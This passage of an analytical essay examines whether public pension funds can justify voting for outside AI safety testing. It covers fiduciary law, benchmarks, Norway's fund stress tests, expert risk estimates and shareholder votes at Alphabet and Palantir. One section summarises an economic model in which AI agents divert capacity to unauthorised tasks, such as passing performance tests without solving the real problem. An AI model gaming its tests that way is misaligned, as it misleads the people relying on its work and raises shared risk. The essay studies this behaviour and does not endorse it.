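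Using outside managers adds a conflict of interest. Tallarita looked at the 20 index funds run by the big three managers that held the most Exxon stock. On plausible assumptions, many of these funds would lose money from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole, so a manager who supported the measure would be acting against the interests of some of its clients. A public fund with a single portfolio avoids this conflict if it votes its own shares. If an outside manager votes them, the votes may reflect a compromise among all the manager's clients.

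BlackRock and State Street now offer a way round this by letting clients opt in to stewardship aimed at reducing the costs that companies impose on others. But Rissman reports that neither presses American companies forcefully, because if they did, they could lose the right to report their large stakes on a short form under February 2025 guidance from the US securities regulator's staff. In a second article titled *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) also acknowledged that current institutions and politics limit how far managers will go.

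If only one developer adopts the tests, some of its customers may move to a rival. The universal owner loses less from this than the specialist does, since it owns the rival too. But if the rival is more careless, the chance of an accident may not fall. The fund would do better to ask every developer for the same tests, as the example assumes.

### Measuring the harm

In the example, trustees only have to decide whether the safety measure lowers the chance of an accident by more or less than 1 percentage point, not estimate the exact reduction. Even this comparison is hard, because there is no record of past AI disasters to base it on.

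Climate risk is much better documented, yet estimates of it still vary widely. According to Rissman, Norway's fund estimated that physical climate damage under current policies would reduce the value of its American shares by 19% on average. In the worst 5% of cases the loss was 27% or more, and the fund warned that its figures were too low. Rissman also cites an estimate by Ortec Finance, a consultancy, that climate damage could cut the investment returns of large American pension funds by up to half by 2050, but Pension Policy International's *US. State And Local Pensions Must Confront AI’s Systemic Risks* cites Ortec for a fall approaching 50% by 2040.

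The Pension Policy International article applies the universal owner argument to AI's electricity use rather than to AI accidents. It cites a forecast that data centres drawing up to 100 gigawatts could open within ten years, many of them powered by gas, and argues that pension funds should press technology companies to use clean energy. Trustees can check a company's emissions each year, but they have no comparable figure for how much safer a model has become.

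The law professor Amanda Rose describes the argument that regulators should make companies report how their activities affect the broader economy, so that index fund managers could identify the costs and push companies to bear them. For AI, useful disclosures might include the results of safety tests and any serious failures during them. Such reports would help trustees see whether a developer was careless, but estimating how much that changes the probability of a disaster would still require a lot of guesswork.

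### Directors have a different duty

A company's board may lawfully refuse what a universal owner rationally and lawfully wants. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to change this by suing the company's directors in Delaware, whose law governs many of America's largest companies. He accused Meta of pursuing profit at the expense of the wider economy. He cited press reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to mental health problems in teenagers, and that the company had spent too little on policing vaccine misinformation and human trafficking.

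McRitchie reasoned that prudent investors diversify, so directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must serve them as diversified investors. On this view, Meta's directors would have to consider how the company's conduct affected everything else its shareholders owned, and the directors' own large holdings of Meta shares would create a conflict of interest. As a fallback, McRitchie suggested applying the new duty only to companies with an outsized effect on the economy, which would surely include the big AI developers.

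In April, Laster dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that a company's directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Laster wrote that this point was so basic that no earlier Delaware decision had needed to state it. Laster accepted that externalities were a serious concern but thought regulation was a better remedy than changing directors' duties.

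In the ruling, Laster wrote that directors "can and should" consider effects on society and the economy when these bear on the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a "pariah" will not prosper for long. A board can therefore adopt outside testing to protect its own business. But when testing would cost the developer more than it saved, as in the second column of the test case, the board has no duty to adopt it for the sake of its shareholders' other investments.

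Whether the board *may* adopt it anyway is less clear. Gordon argues that courts would protect directors who did, because judges rarely second-guess an honest business decision. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls the outcome in *McRitchie* unsurprising but raises the concern that the decision's broad wording casts doubt on what boards are free to do. In practice, a board that wanted the tests could nearly always point to some long-term benefit to the company.

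Laster noted that Delaware law also allows founders or shareholders to write a duty to diversified investors into a company's charter. A company can achieve something similar by becoming a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic has. But few shareholders seem to want this at companies they already own. In 2021 the Shareholder Commons, a group that promotes universal ownership, filed 15 proposals asking companies to convert. Rissman reports that the proposals generally won 2% to 3% of the votes, with a high of 12% at Yelp.

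Those votes fit the theory poorly. Diversified institutions own most of the shares in large American companies (75% of Meta's publicly traded class, for instance), so most of them must have voted against or abstained. They may have thought conversion was a poor method. But if universal owners saw themselves as the theory describes, one would expect more than 3% support for a change designed to benefit them.

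Rissman expects more conflict between the two sets of duties. Trustees who cannot persuade a board could campaign against its directors, but directors who fail to win a majority may stay because the board can refuse their resignations. John Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, also expects friction among shareholders. He expects universal owners to resist companies that harm the rest of the market, while hedge funds with a few large holdings will want those companies to maximise their own profits.

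### Competition law and legitimacy

Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, two law professors whom Laster quotes at length, warn that acting in the interest of a whole portfolio has "a dark side". An investor who owns every company in an industry gains if those companies all produce less and charge more, while customers lose. A fund that owned every AI developer could profit in the same way from a joint slowdown that it described as a safety measure.

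Gordon replies that lowering systematic risk is different, because preventing an economy-wide disaster helps workers and consumers as well as shareholders. That is a good answer for tests that prevent accidents, but it is less convincing for an agreement about release dates, which could make everyone safer and also keep prices high.

Alex Friedman, a co-founder of Novata, has proposed that sovereign funds, public pension funds and endowments form a "capital compact" on AI. In the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda* (2026), Friedman writes that these investors manage more than $75 trillion. Members would invest only if companies and asset managers met agreed oversight standards, with independent safety audits for companies in high-risk fields. A neutral non-profit would collect the data and publish anonymous benchmarks.

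The compact would reduce free-riding because its members would share the cost of the research. Friedman says it carries "no antitrust risk" because American insurers have long pooled their loss data through a similar body. That comparison applies to the benchmarks but not to the threat to withhold money from companies that fail the standards, which looks more like a boycott. A narrow agreement to ask for audits may well be lawful, but funds would want legal advice before signing.

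Even when the pressure is lawful, critics can ask who gave pension trustees the authority to set AI policy. Kahan and Rock ask why people who cannot agree on a policy as voters would agree on one as shareholders. Politicians have begun to object too. In February 2026 the chair of the US House committee that oversees pensions told CalPERS that its climate programme and labour standards were prohibited activities, and hinted at extending federal pension law to state funds.

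Tallarita worries that citizens who trust index funds to deal with climate change may become less willing to accept painful regulation. The columnist Matt Levine replied to an early draft of Tallarita's article that if policymakers will not act, BlackRock will probably do something anyway. Levine is partly right, because anyone who votes for testing can also support a law that requires it. Trustees could reduce Tallarita's concern by saying publicly that they would prefer such a law.

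### Whether courts and regulators accept the argument

No court appears to have upheld a public fund's decision to accept a loss at one company to protect the rest of its portfolio. *McRitchie* leaves the question open because Laster did not rule on the duties of pension trustees. He set aside two reports on how investors should behave because they did not discuss the duties of corporate directors.

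British officials have come closest to accepting this argument. Rissman reports that the UK's Pensions Regulator considers managing systemic risk core to trusteeship. The government's draft guidance of November 2026 also supports weighing such risks. Its wording deserves some weight because, as IPE notes, Robin Knowles, a High Court judge, led the group that drafted it.

But the draft is only guidance for private schemes, and it leaves open how much return trustees may give up. In UK Parliament's *Workplace Pensions* (2026), a Conservative MP asked what the government had done to assess the effect on people's pensions if trustees cited systemic risk as a reason to choose lower-yielding investments, and the minister gave no estimate.

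In the United States, public pension officials in Maryland, Vermont and Connecticut have included systemic risk in their voting guidelines, and Vermont's include an explicit threat to oppose directors over it. Minnesota's investment board has said market returns depend on the long-term health of the economy. These are the funds' own interpretations of their duties, and judges may not test them soon because few members have standing to sue.

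Opponents want legislatures to settle the matter first. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts conservative bills for state lawmakers, has written one that would exclude from the definition of "material" risk any part of a risk that is mainly "systemic, general, or not investment-specific in nature". A state that adopted it would almost explicitly rule out the universal owner argument. Florida's existing statute also weighs against the argument, though less explicitly.

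Elsewhere, the case that the law permits investors to act on this argument is fairly strong. Gordon argues that votes to reduce systematic risk meet the "exclusive benefit" standard of federal pension law because they aim only at the beneficiaries' financial return. Most states have borrowed that standard's wording, and the wording of New Zealand's statute fits the argument even better.

The case for requiring trustees to act is much weaker. Gordon says that pension managers who never think about systematic risk are falling short, and Pension Policy International goes further and argues that trustees who conclude they can help avert such a risk have a duty to try. But trustees who expected testing to lower the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point could still lawfully vote against it. In the worked example, voting against it would save the fund an expected $150 million if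 the fund's vote decided the outcome.

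## Why catastrophic risk strains return mandates

Return mandates suit losses that a fund can measure, compare with earlier losses and eventually recover from. A severe AI accident might not be that kind of loss. It could hit every fund and index at once, kill people without moving share prices much, or leave no surviving beneficiaries. Even a trustee who accepts the universal owner argument would struggle to apply a return mandate in these cases.

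### How a benchmark hides the gain from safety

Fund owners usually judge a manager by relative return, which is the fund's return minus its benchmark's. A shareholder vote for safety barely affects relative return, because the benchmark contains the same companies. For example, if an AI developer makes up 1% of both the fund and its benchmark, a change in the developer's share price affects both returns equally.

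| What happens | Fund | Benchmark | Relative return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing takes 2% off the developer's value | −0.02% | −0.02% | 0 |
| An accident takes 30% off the whole market | −30% | −30% | 0 |
| The manager has sold the developer, whose shares then rise 50% | 0 | +0.5% | −0.5 points |

The manager is neither blamed for the cost of testing nor credited with preventing an accident. The manager can therefore vote for testing without penalty, but has little reason to spend money on research or on persuading other shareholders. Selling shares, however, immediately makes the fund's return differ from its benchmark's. In Norway this now applies to every new sale, because temporary rules have stopped the formal exclusions, which also removed companies from the benchmark.

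The Norwegian fund's risk limits work the same way. The fund is run by Norges Bank Investment Management, a division of the central bank. According to the division's publication *Stress testing*, the fund's expected gap below its benchmark in its worst years must average no more than 3.75 percentage points. At the end of 2025 the expected gap was about 1 point. A crash that cut both the fund and its benchmark by 35% would not count toward that limit.

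Norges Bank Investment Management wrote in its September letter to the finance ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), that the risk from a concentrated index "must be accepted". It argued that its freedom to depart from the benchmark exists to earn extra return, and that using this freedom to reduce concentration would make its performance hard to evaluate. Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, had already told reporters when he presented the 2025 results that the fund did not have "that kind of risk budget" for selling out of AI companies, and that any such change would come through the mandate (IPE, 2026).

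Protecting Norway from a market-wide loss is therefore mostly the ministry's job, though the Bank has a duty to advise it. American pension boards have more freedom. California's duties of loyalty and prudence include no requirement to beat an index, so a board there could judge a vote by its effect on the fund's total return, even if it pays its managers for relative return.

### What Norway's fund tests for

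Stress tests measure total losses. Each year, Norges Bank Investment Management estimates how the fund it manages would fare in a few very bad scenarios. The latest estimates cover the portfolio at the end of 2025.

| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI correction | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| World splits into economic blocs | −49% | −5% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% |
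| Extreme weather | −24% | −10% | −20% |

In the "AI correction" scenario, companies' spending on AI fails to raise productivity, so investors cut their profit forecasts and demand more compensation for holding shares. The scenario does not involve a safety failure. A milder version from 2024 produced the 18% loss that Javier Capape mentioned to DW. The estimated loss has since nearly doubled, partly because the market has become more concentrated. IPE reported that the fund's eight largest shareholdings at the end of 2025 were all technology companies and made up 20% of the whole fund. According to Digi.no's *Tangen*, Tangen has said that problems used to differ from company to company, but a single problem could now cause severe losses across much of the portfolio.

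A safety failure could start the opposite way, with AI that works extremely well but does something nobody wanted. It might also remove the protection that bonds provide in the AI correction, where central banks cut interest rates and bonds gain 10%. If an accident damaged payment systems and power grids, and bonds lost 10% while everything else matched the AI correction, the fund would lose about 40%.

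None of the published scenarios involves such an accident. The Bank chooses them by weighing probability against severity, and it acknowledges that a catastrophic scenario can be left out if it is unlikely enough. But it does have a way to assess events with no close precedent. Norges Bank Investment Management explained in its letter that staff assign probabilities to a separate set of geopolitical scenarios and review them every quarter. They could do the same for an AI accident, but outsiders cannot tell whether they already do because the details are secret.

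### How Tangen thinks the fund could be lost

Tangen (2026) said in *The Finance Speech*, given in Arendal on 11 August, that the fund could disappear. His main scenario was a repeat of the Great Depression, in which an AI bubble bursts while a trade war between the United States and China escalates, and businesses and households all cut their debts and spending at once.

Tangen assumed that shares would lose at least 80% of their value. The fund would shrink from more than 22,000 billion kroner to less than 10,000 billion, and the amount the government could spend from it each year would fall from 579 billion kroner to about 290 billion. A recovery might take a decade, during which politicians would be tempted to overspend. Norway set up an earlier state fund in 1904 to protect the country against disasters, invested it in British, French and German government bonds, and wound it up in 1925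 after the First World War had destroyed much of its value.

Tangen mentioned physical catastrophes only briefly in the speech before moving on to likelier dangers. He said nuclear war or biological terrorism would make the fund "worthless to us", and Norwegians would then have "entirely different concerns". He discussed AI as an overpriced investment, never as the cause of an accident. His mention of biological terrorism came closest to an AI risk, since AI might help someone make a weapon, but he did not make that connection.

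It is hard to tell how likely he thinks a total loss is. The official English text, an AI translation, quotes him as calling it "fairly likely", while European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG could ‘disappear’ if market collapses* (2026) quotes the same remark as "not totally improbable".

### Whether extinction counts as a loss

In the worked example of a $100 billion pension fund, safety testing pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a 30% loss by 1 percentage point, or the chance of a 100% loss by 0.3 points. If human extinction is treated as a 100% loss, it gives the fund a stronger reason to support testing than any market crash does. But extinction may not qualify as a loss under the fund's mandate, because nobody would be left to be paid.

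Suppose testing cuts the chance of extinction by half a percentage point and does nothing else. If the fund counts extinction as a total loss, it gives up $300 million to avoid an expected loss of $500 million. If it leaves extinction out of its calculation, it gives up $300 million with no expected benefit.

The argument for counting a catastrophe that destroys the whole fund is that every promised pension would go unpaid, so the fund would have failed completely at its one task. Leaving it out would also mean, absurdly, that trustees had a strong reason to prevent a disaster that destroyed 99% of the fund but no reason to prevent one that destroyed all of it.

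A counterargument is that extinction has no financial return, good or bad, because pensions are paid to living people. When a member with no dependants dies, the plan stops paying and its actuary records a saving. If everyone dies, the plan's debts disappear along with its assets, and no pensioner or taxpayer is left short of money.

Economists also have difficulty valuing extinction. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) is a paper on AI share prices that AI agents wrote from a human outline. In its human-written preface, Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, remarks that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined than as zero. The distinction matters in one of the paper's AI-written calculations, which scores extinction higher than survival because it sets the wellbeing of an extinct population at zero but gives living people negative wellbeing at every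 level of consumption.

Counting extinction as a loss seems the better reading, because trustees have to judge a risk beforehand, while their members are alive and want to stay alive. But neither California's constitution nor Norway's mandate settles the point, so a cautious board would not want its case to depend on it. Usually it would not have to, because tests that catch a model capable of killing everyone would probably also catch lesser dangers that would leave both survivors and a portfolio. The board would still need this reading to justify precautions that help only against extinction.

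### What share prices leave out

Trustees may not be able to rely on share prices to estimate the danger of AI. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, gives reasons to doubt that investors would mark down AI shares if the technology were dangerous.

In his model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits that capacity between the firm's work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem behind it. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. As agents divert more capacity, they raise the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output.

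Market prices somewhat limit how much capacity agents divert from their firms' work. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which draws agents back to the firm's work. But a loss that hits every firm would shrink profits without lowering the agents' scores. As the risk of that loss rises, useful work becomes less rewarding and agents divert more, which raises the risk again. With one set of illustrative numbers, the economy can settle with agents diverting either 3% or 87% of their capacity.

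Investors then make matters worse by collectively building too much AI capacity, even though none of them makes a mistake. Each one accounts for how a common loss would affect its own shares, but treats the probability of that loss as fixed because a single firm's AI hardly changes it. In one example, they install 1 unit of AI capacity when about 0.86 would be best for human welfare.

Share prices may not fall as the danger grows. Suppose a disaster would halve everyone's income, including dividends. A share would pay half as much, but people with half the income would value each dollar twice as much. Under Pinter's assumption about how people value consumption, these two effects cancel, so for a given amount of investment, the total value of shares is the same whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%. The effects would not cancel under other assumptions, but a high share price is still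 poor evidence that a technology is safe.

The finding that markets build too much AI does not always hold. When Pinter adds a second industry, more AI in one can draw agents in the other back to useful work, and investors may then build too little. The model also excludes extinction, because it assumes that some income survives the common loss. To gauge scale, Pinter asked four AI models for plausible numbers. Their 12 central assessments implied that agents would divert about 1% to 7% of capacity and that the annual chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%. These figures are guesses, and Pinter presents them as exploratory.

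Pinter's most useful result for a universal owner is that people would gain if all firms moved a little money from AI capacity to checking what their agents do, a shift investors could seek together. Spending more on checks without cutting capacity might not help, because additional useful work pushes up wages and makes that work less profitable. This gives some support for asking every developer for the same tests, though the firms in Pinter's model use AI agents rather than release new AI models.

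### AI shares as insurance against AI

*Hedging the Singularity* reaches a more awkward conclusion for anyone who wants funds to be wary of AI companies. It models a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. In that event, total consumption jumps by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less. Listed AI companies do well, and their share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%.

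The household wants to insure itself by owning more of the AI business, but it cannot buy the stakes held by founders and early investors. Listed AI shares are the best insurance available, so demand for them pushes up their price. If a singularity has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. At a 0.1% chance, the multiples are almost equal, at 10.4 and 9.8.

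Shares cannot insure anyone against extinction, so the premium on AI shares shrinks if a singularity might kill everyone. If one in five singularities killed everyone, AI shares would trade at 20.5 times dividends. They would trade at 21.2 times dividends if a singularity were slightly less likely (0.8% a year) and never killed anybody. An investor could hardly tell from the price whether the technology was harmless or might end the human race.

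The insurance argument gives a public pension fund a reason to hold more AI shares. If AI put many of a state's residents out of work, the state would collect less income tax just as its pension fund's AI shares soared, and the fund would need less help from taxpayers. But the more AI shares a fund buys, the further testing must reduce the risk for the fund to gain financially, as in the worked example. The shares would also be poor insurance against an AI accident, since they would probably fall more than other shares after one. A fund could reasonably own AI shares and still vote for testing.

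The paper deserves caution because Chen says in the preface that one of its three propositions is incorrect as written, though it is not one of the two about share prices, and because the paper's comparison with real stock prices is loose. But the basic logic does not depend on the exact figures. People who fear that AI will take their income have a reason to own the companies that would receive it.

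### How widely expert estimates differ

If prices are uninformative, trustees have to get their estimates from experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

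The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each covering only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this first assuming business as usual, then assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

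| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Precautions cut the chance for dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, ten times what the worked example requires. The value of that cut to the example's fund depends on the size of the loss. A $100 billion loss, just enough to qualify as a catastrophe, is less than 0.1% of the value of the world's listed shares. The fund would lose about $90 million, so a 10-point reduction would be worth $9 million to it. If the catastrophe cost the fund 30% of its value, the same reduction would be worth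 $3 billion. Testing costs the fund $300 million, so a trustee could use the survey to justify voting for or against it. The precautions are also a package of measures, of which outside testing might be a small part.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their experts know about AI but have no proven record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Some risks had as few as 34 raters. Because the risks overlap, the 24 figures can't be added together to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, which nobody estimated.

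Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap arises because one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths rather than one million. But a disaster on that scale is closer to what would wreck a portfolio. If the true probability were 0.35%, even eliminating the risk would fall short of the reduction of 1 percentage point required for a 30% loss, and would barely exceed the 0.3 points required for a total loss.

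El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the idea that AI will destroy humanity "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble" and argues that it distracts from surveillance and the concentration of computing power. Nobody has demonstrated a probability for such a catastrophe, but prudence has never required one. Norway's fund already plans for world trade breaking up into blocs without knowing how likely that is.

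A sceptical trustee also cannot set the alarming estimates aside. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that testing would cut the chance of a 30% loss by only 0.1 percentage points, and 20% likely that it would cut it by 5 points. The average is 1.08 points, which is enough for a yes vote, and almost all of it comes from the estimate she considers unlikely. Averaging is the standard way to handle uncertainty, but here it gives a lot of influence to whoever can make a frightening number sound plausible. The duty of prudence does little to correct this, because a board that carefully documented either estimate would probably have met that duty.

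### Harm that never reaches the portfolio

A million deaths would be a catastrophe by the survey's definition, but they might barely affect a global fund's value. A million people are about 0.012% of the world's population. If the economic damage were proportional, the $100 billion fund would lose $12 million, so even certainty of preventing all those deaths would not justify losing $300 million in value on financial grounds.

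Real disasters usually hurt markets far more than that. Norges Bank Investment Management calculates that a repeat of February and March 2020, when Covid spread around the world, would take 13.3% off its current portfolio. But that fall reflected lockdowns and fear more than the number of deaths. Share prices recovered within months, while the pandemic went on killing people for years. Similarly, in the fund's extreme weather scenario, crops fail in two of the world's main food-growing regions at the same time. The estimated 20% loss reflects the effect on inflation, growth and asset prices, so hunger counts only if it changes one of those.

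Return mandates may account for the loss of liberty even less well than the loss of life. The experts gave an 18% chance of catastrophe from AI concentrating power and wealth, and their scale of harms included a permanent slide into authoritarian rule. Shareholders could profit greatly from that outcome if the companies gaining power were in the index. Britain's draft guidance lets trustees consider members' future cost of living, but that does not include the loss of the right to vote.

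Saeri and colleagues also asked experts who was most exposed to each risk. The experts ranked AI users and the general public highest, AI developers in the middle, and the companies that supply computing power and data lowest. A pension fund owns shares in the developers and suppliers, which suggests that much of the harm would fall outside its portfolio. However, the experts also considered finance and information businesses highly vulnerable, and funds own many of those. A trustee would need a non-financial reason to act on harm outside the portfolio, and most return mandates restrict or forbid acting for such reasons.

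### Pensioners, younger members and people not yet born

Even when a disaster would clearly cost the fund money, the fund's members do not all face the same risk. Suppose testing permanently lowered the yearly chance of a market-wide disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%. For a pensioner who lives another ten years, the chance of seeing one would fall from about 5% to 4%. For a 20-year-old with 60 years to live, it would fall from about 26% to 21%.

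Delay also affects the pensioner and the student differently. If testing held up an AI system that helps to find new medicines, a cure might arrive too late for the pensioner but in plenty of time for the student. Voting for testing therefore tends to favour the young over the old, and voting against it does the reverse, so a board with a duty to treat both fairly has to choose between them. Their interests differ much less if most of the danger lies in the next few years, when both are likely to be alive.

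Norway's fund has the longest horizon of all. It exists to build wealth "for current and future generations", according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017), and the government plans to spend only the expected real return, so in principle the money lasts for ever. If such a fund faced a constant 0.5% yearly chance of destruction, it would last 200 years on average, and cutting the chance to 0.4% would add 50 years. But the risk is also a reason to save less, because money set aside for Norwegians in 2200 is worth less today if the fund may not survive. A government that took extinction seriously could therefore argue for spending more on people alive now.

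Fairness between generations is a better argument for preventing a disaster that people would survive than for preventing extinction. If an accident ruins a fund, its future members unfairly lose money they would have needed. But if the accident kills everyone, those members never exist, and it is hard to say that the fund has treated them unfairly.

Younger members may not be able to enforce that fairness. The four young Canadians suing CPP Investments over climate risk had a hearing in Toronto on 12 November 2026. Shift, a campaign group that supports the case, reports in *Protect our pensions* (2026) that the fund argued it owes no fiduciary duty to them or any other contributor or beneficiary. Brezden (2026), in *CPP Investments Claims No Direct Fiduciary Duty*, reports that the fund asked the judge to dismiss the claim. If the fund wins on the question of duty, it will still have its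 statutory duties, but a 20-year-old who thought it was ignoring the dangers of AI would probably have to complain to a politician instead of a court.

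## What public funds have done at AI companies

State investors have voted against the boards of AI companies over surveillance, misinformation and human rights. They have had almost no chance to vote on catastrophic risk, because hardly anyone has put it on a ballot. None of 19 recent shareholder proposals about AI at eight large companies addressed it.

### What Norway asked for in 2023

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which manages Norway's fund, has the most detailed voting record and publishes its votes with written reasons. It set out its position in a 2023 paper on responsible AI by Nicolai Tangen, the chief executive, and Carine Smith Ihenacho, who heads governance and compliance. NBIM holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. It expects companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested a system, and to give auditors or regulators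 enough information to check. It also expects extra controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society.

They also want AI systems to be "independently verified and regularly audited over time". That comes close to the outside testing in the test case, but they don't ask for checks before release, which could delay sales.

Tangen and Ihenacho argue partly from portfolio value. They write that the fund, as a "long-term, diversified financial investor", would benefit through its companies from comprehensive AI regulation, which would make markets more predictable and could settle who is liable for harm. This is a mild version of the universal owner argument. They also warn of "severe and uncharted risks", but their examples are harms such as lost privacy, discrimination and large-scale misinformation. They ask for human oversight but don't discuss AI systems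 that escape it.

NBIM has since become less willing to side with shareholders against boards on such subjects. Its *Responsible investment 2025* stresses what is financially material. IPE reports that the fund backed 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before, and that its rate of support fell from 34% to 23%. These figures imply that it had about a third fewer proposals to vote on, so its caution explains only part of the drop in the number it backed.

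### The vote at Alphabet

At Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026, NBIM voted against the board's advice for a proposal requesting a report on how the company controls customer data. Zevin Asset Management (2026), the investment firm behind the proposal, wanted the report to cover data that passes through Google's services and its cloud business.

The investors' main worry was what governments do with Google's technology. They asked whether gaps in Alphabet's rules could help governments with "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" (Beatrice Nolan, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, 2026). They also asked whether Google can see how a government customer uses its AI. Their example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. More than 40 investors joined the campaign, but together they held only about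 0.05% of Alphabet, so NBIM's support mattered to them.

The proposal failed with 6% support, receiving 744 million votes for and 11.6 billion against. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of all votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates support outside Class B at 18.5%.

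Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so the estimate is based on the assumption that all Class B holders voted with the board. If some of them voted yes or didn't vote, support among the other shareholders was lower than 18.5%. The figures in the last column of the table are therefore upper limits, and the method isn't conservative for shareholder proposals, although it is described that way in the analysis.

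| Proposal at Alphabet | NBIM's vote | Support, all votes | Estimated support outside Class B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climate goals and data centres' power use | Against | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Water use in AI development | Against | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Control of customer data | For | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | Against | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% | 28.6% |
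| Data used to train AI | Against | 12.2% | 37.6% |

NBIM may have cast about a tenth of the votes for the customer data proposal at Alphabet. Universal Asset Owners (2026) reports that NBIM owned 1.24% of Apple in June, and the estimate assumes that it held a similar share of Alphabet's one-vote stock.

Its vote on the audit committee proposal is harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper. SHARE (2026), a Canadian shareholder group, filed the proposal jointly with the fund manager Parnassus and the Danish pension company PFA. They objected that Alphabet's board had removed civil and human rights from the audit committee's duties in October 2025, which left no committee clearly responsible for AI's risks to people. The board replied that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee the same month. That committee met once in 2025. NBIM nevertheless saw no "significant gaps" in how Alphabet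 managed these risks.

That vote is defensible. Tangen and Ihenacho wanted accountable boards but didn't specify a committee, and an audit committee already has plenty to do. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting, suggests that other shareholders may have had the same concern. Still, one meeting is weak evidence of good oversight. NBIM also voted to re-elect all ten directors, so none of them lost its support over its objections on customer data and misinformation.

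### Palantir and the charge of politics

NBIM went further at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, armed forces and companies. In June 2026 the fund backed all three shareholder proposals there, two on human rights and one on political spending. A week earlier, it had backed five of ten shareholder proposals at Meta. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review at software developing firm* (2026), a Bloomberg report, treats the Palantir votes as a sign that the fund is becoming more political under pressure from the Norwegian public.

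The Palantir votes were unusual, since the fund followed boards on 94% of resolutions in 2025. But NBIM's written reasons for them were word for word the same as those it gave for the Alphabet proposals on customer data and misinformation. Either it applied one standard to both companies or it used boilerplate to cover a political decision, and the published record doesn't show which.

### What the proposals ask for

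The 19 proposals come from 2026 ballots and from filings for 2027. Most ask for a report, so the table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Number | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy, water and data-centre costs | 5 | Alphabet (2), Amazon, Meta, Southern Company |
| Human rights | 4 | Alphabet, Palantir (2), Shopify |
| Return on AI spending | 4 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle |
| Disclosure on training data or misinformation | 3 | Alphabet (2), Meta |
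| Labour | 2 | Amazon, Walmart |
| Board oversight | 1 | Alphabet |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | None |

These aren't all the AI proposals of the period. In Canada, for example, the investor group MÉDAC asked 14 companies to sign the federal government's AI code of conduct and lost nine shareholder votes (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). But the wider American market looks much the same. Patterson, Harrison and Kalb (2026), in *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends*, reviewed votes at about 3,000 companies for the consultancy Aon and found that AI proposals generally concerned board oversight, misuse of data, inaccurate information, and effects on workers and the environment.

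The misinformation proposal at Alphabet, available in a database run by PRI, quotes a reviewer who thought Google's video generator could create disinformation "on a catastrophic scale". But the danger it describes is false content, and a report on that would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

All four proposals for 2027 come from SOC Investment Group, a labour-linked organisation that campaigns for pension savers. It wants Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to disclose how much revenue their AI products bring in and how much they would need for a competitive return on their spending. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that even the leading developers acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential" risks to society, but none of the four proposals is about those risks.

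That choice makes legal sense because return on spending is plainly a financial factor, so even a Florida trustee could support the proposals. But they could help or harm safety. A company that had to publish poor returns might spend less on training larger models, or it might rush products out to improve its returns.

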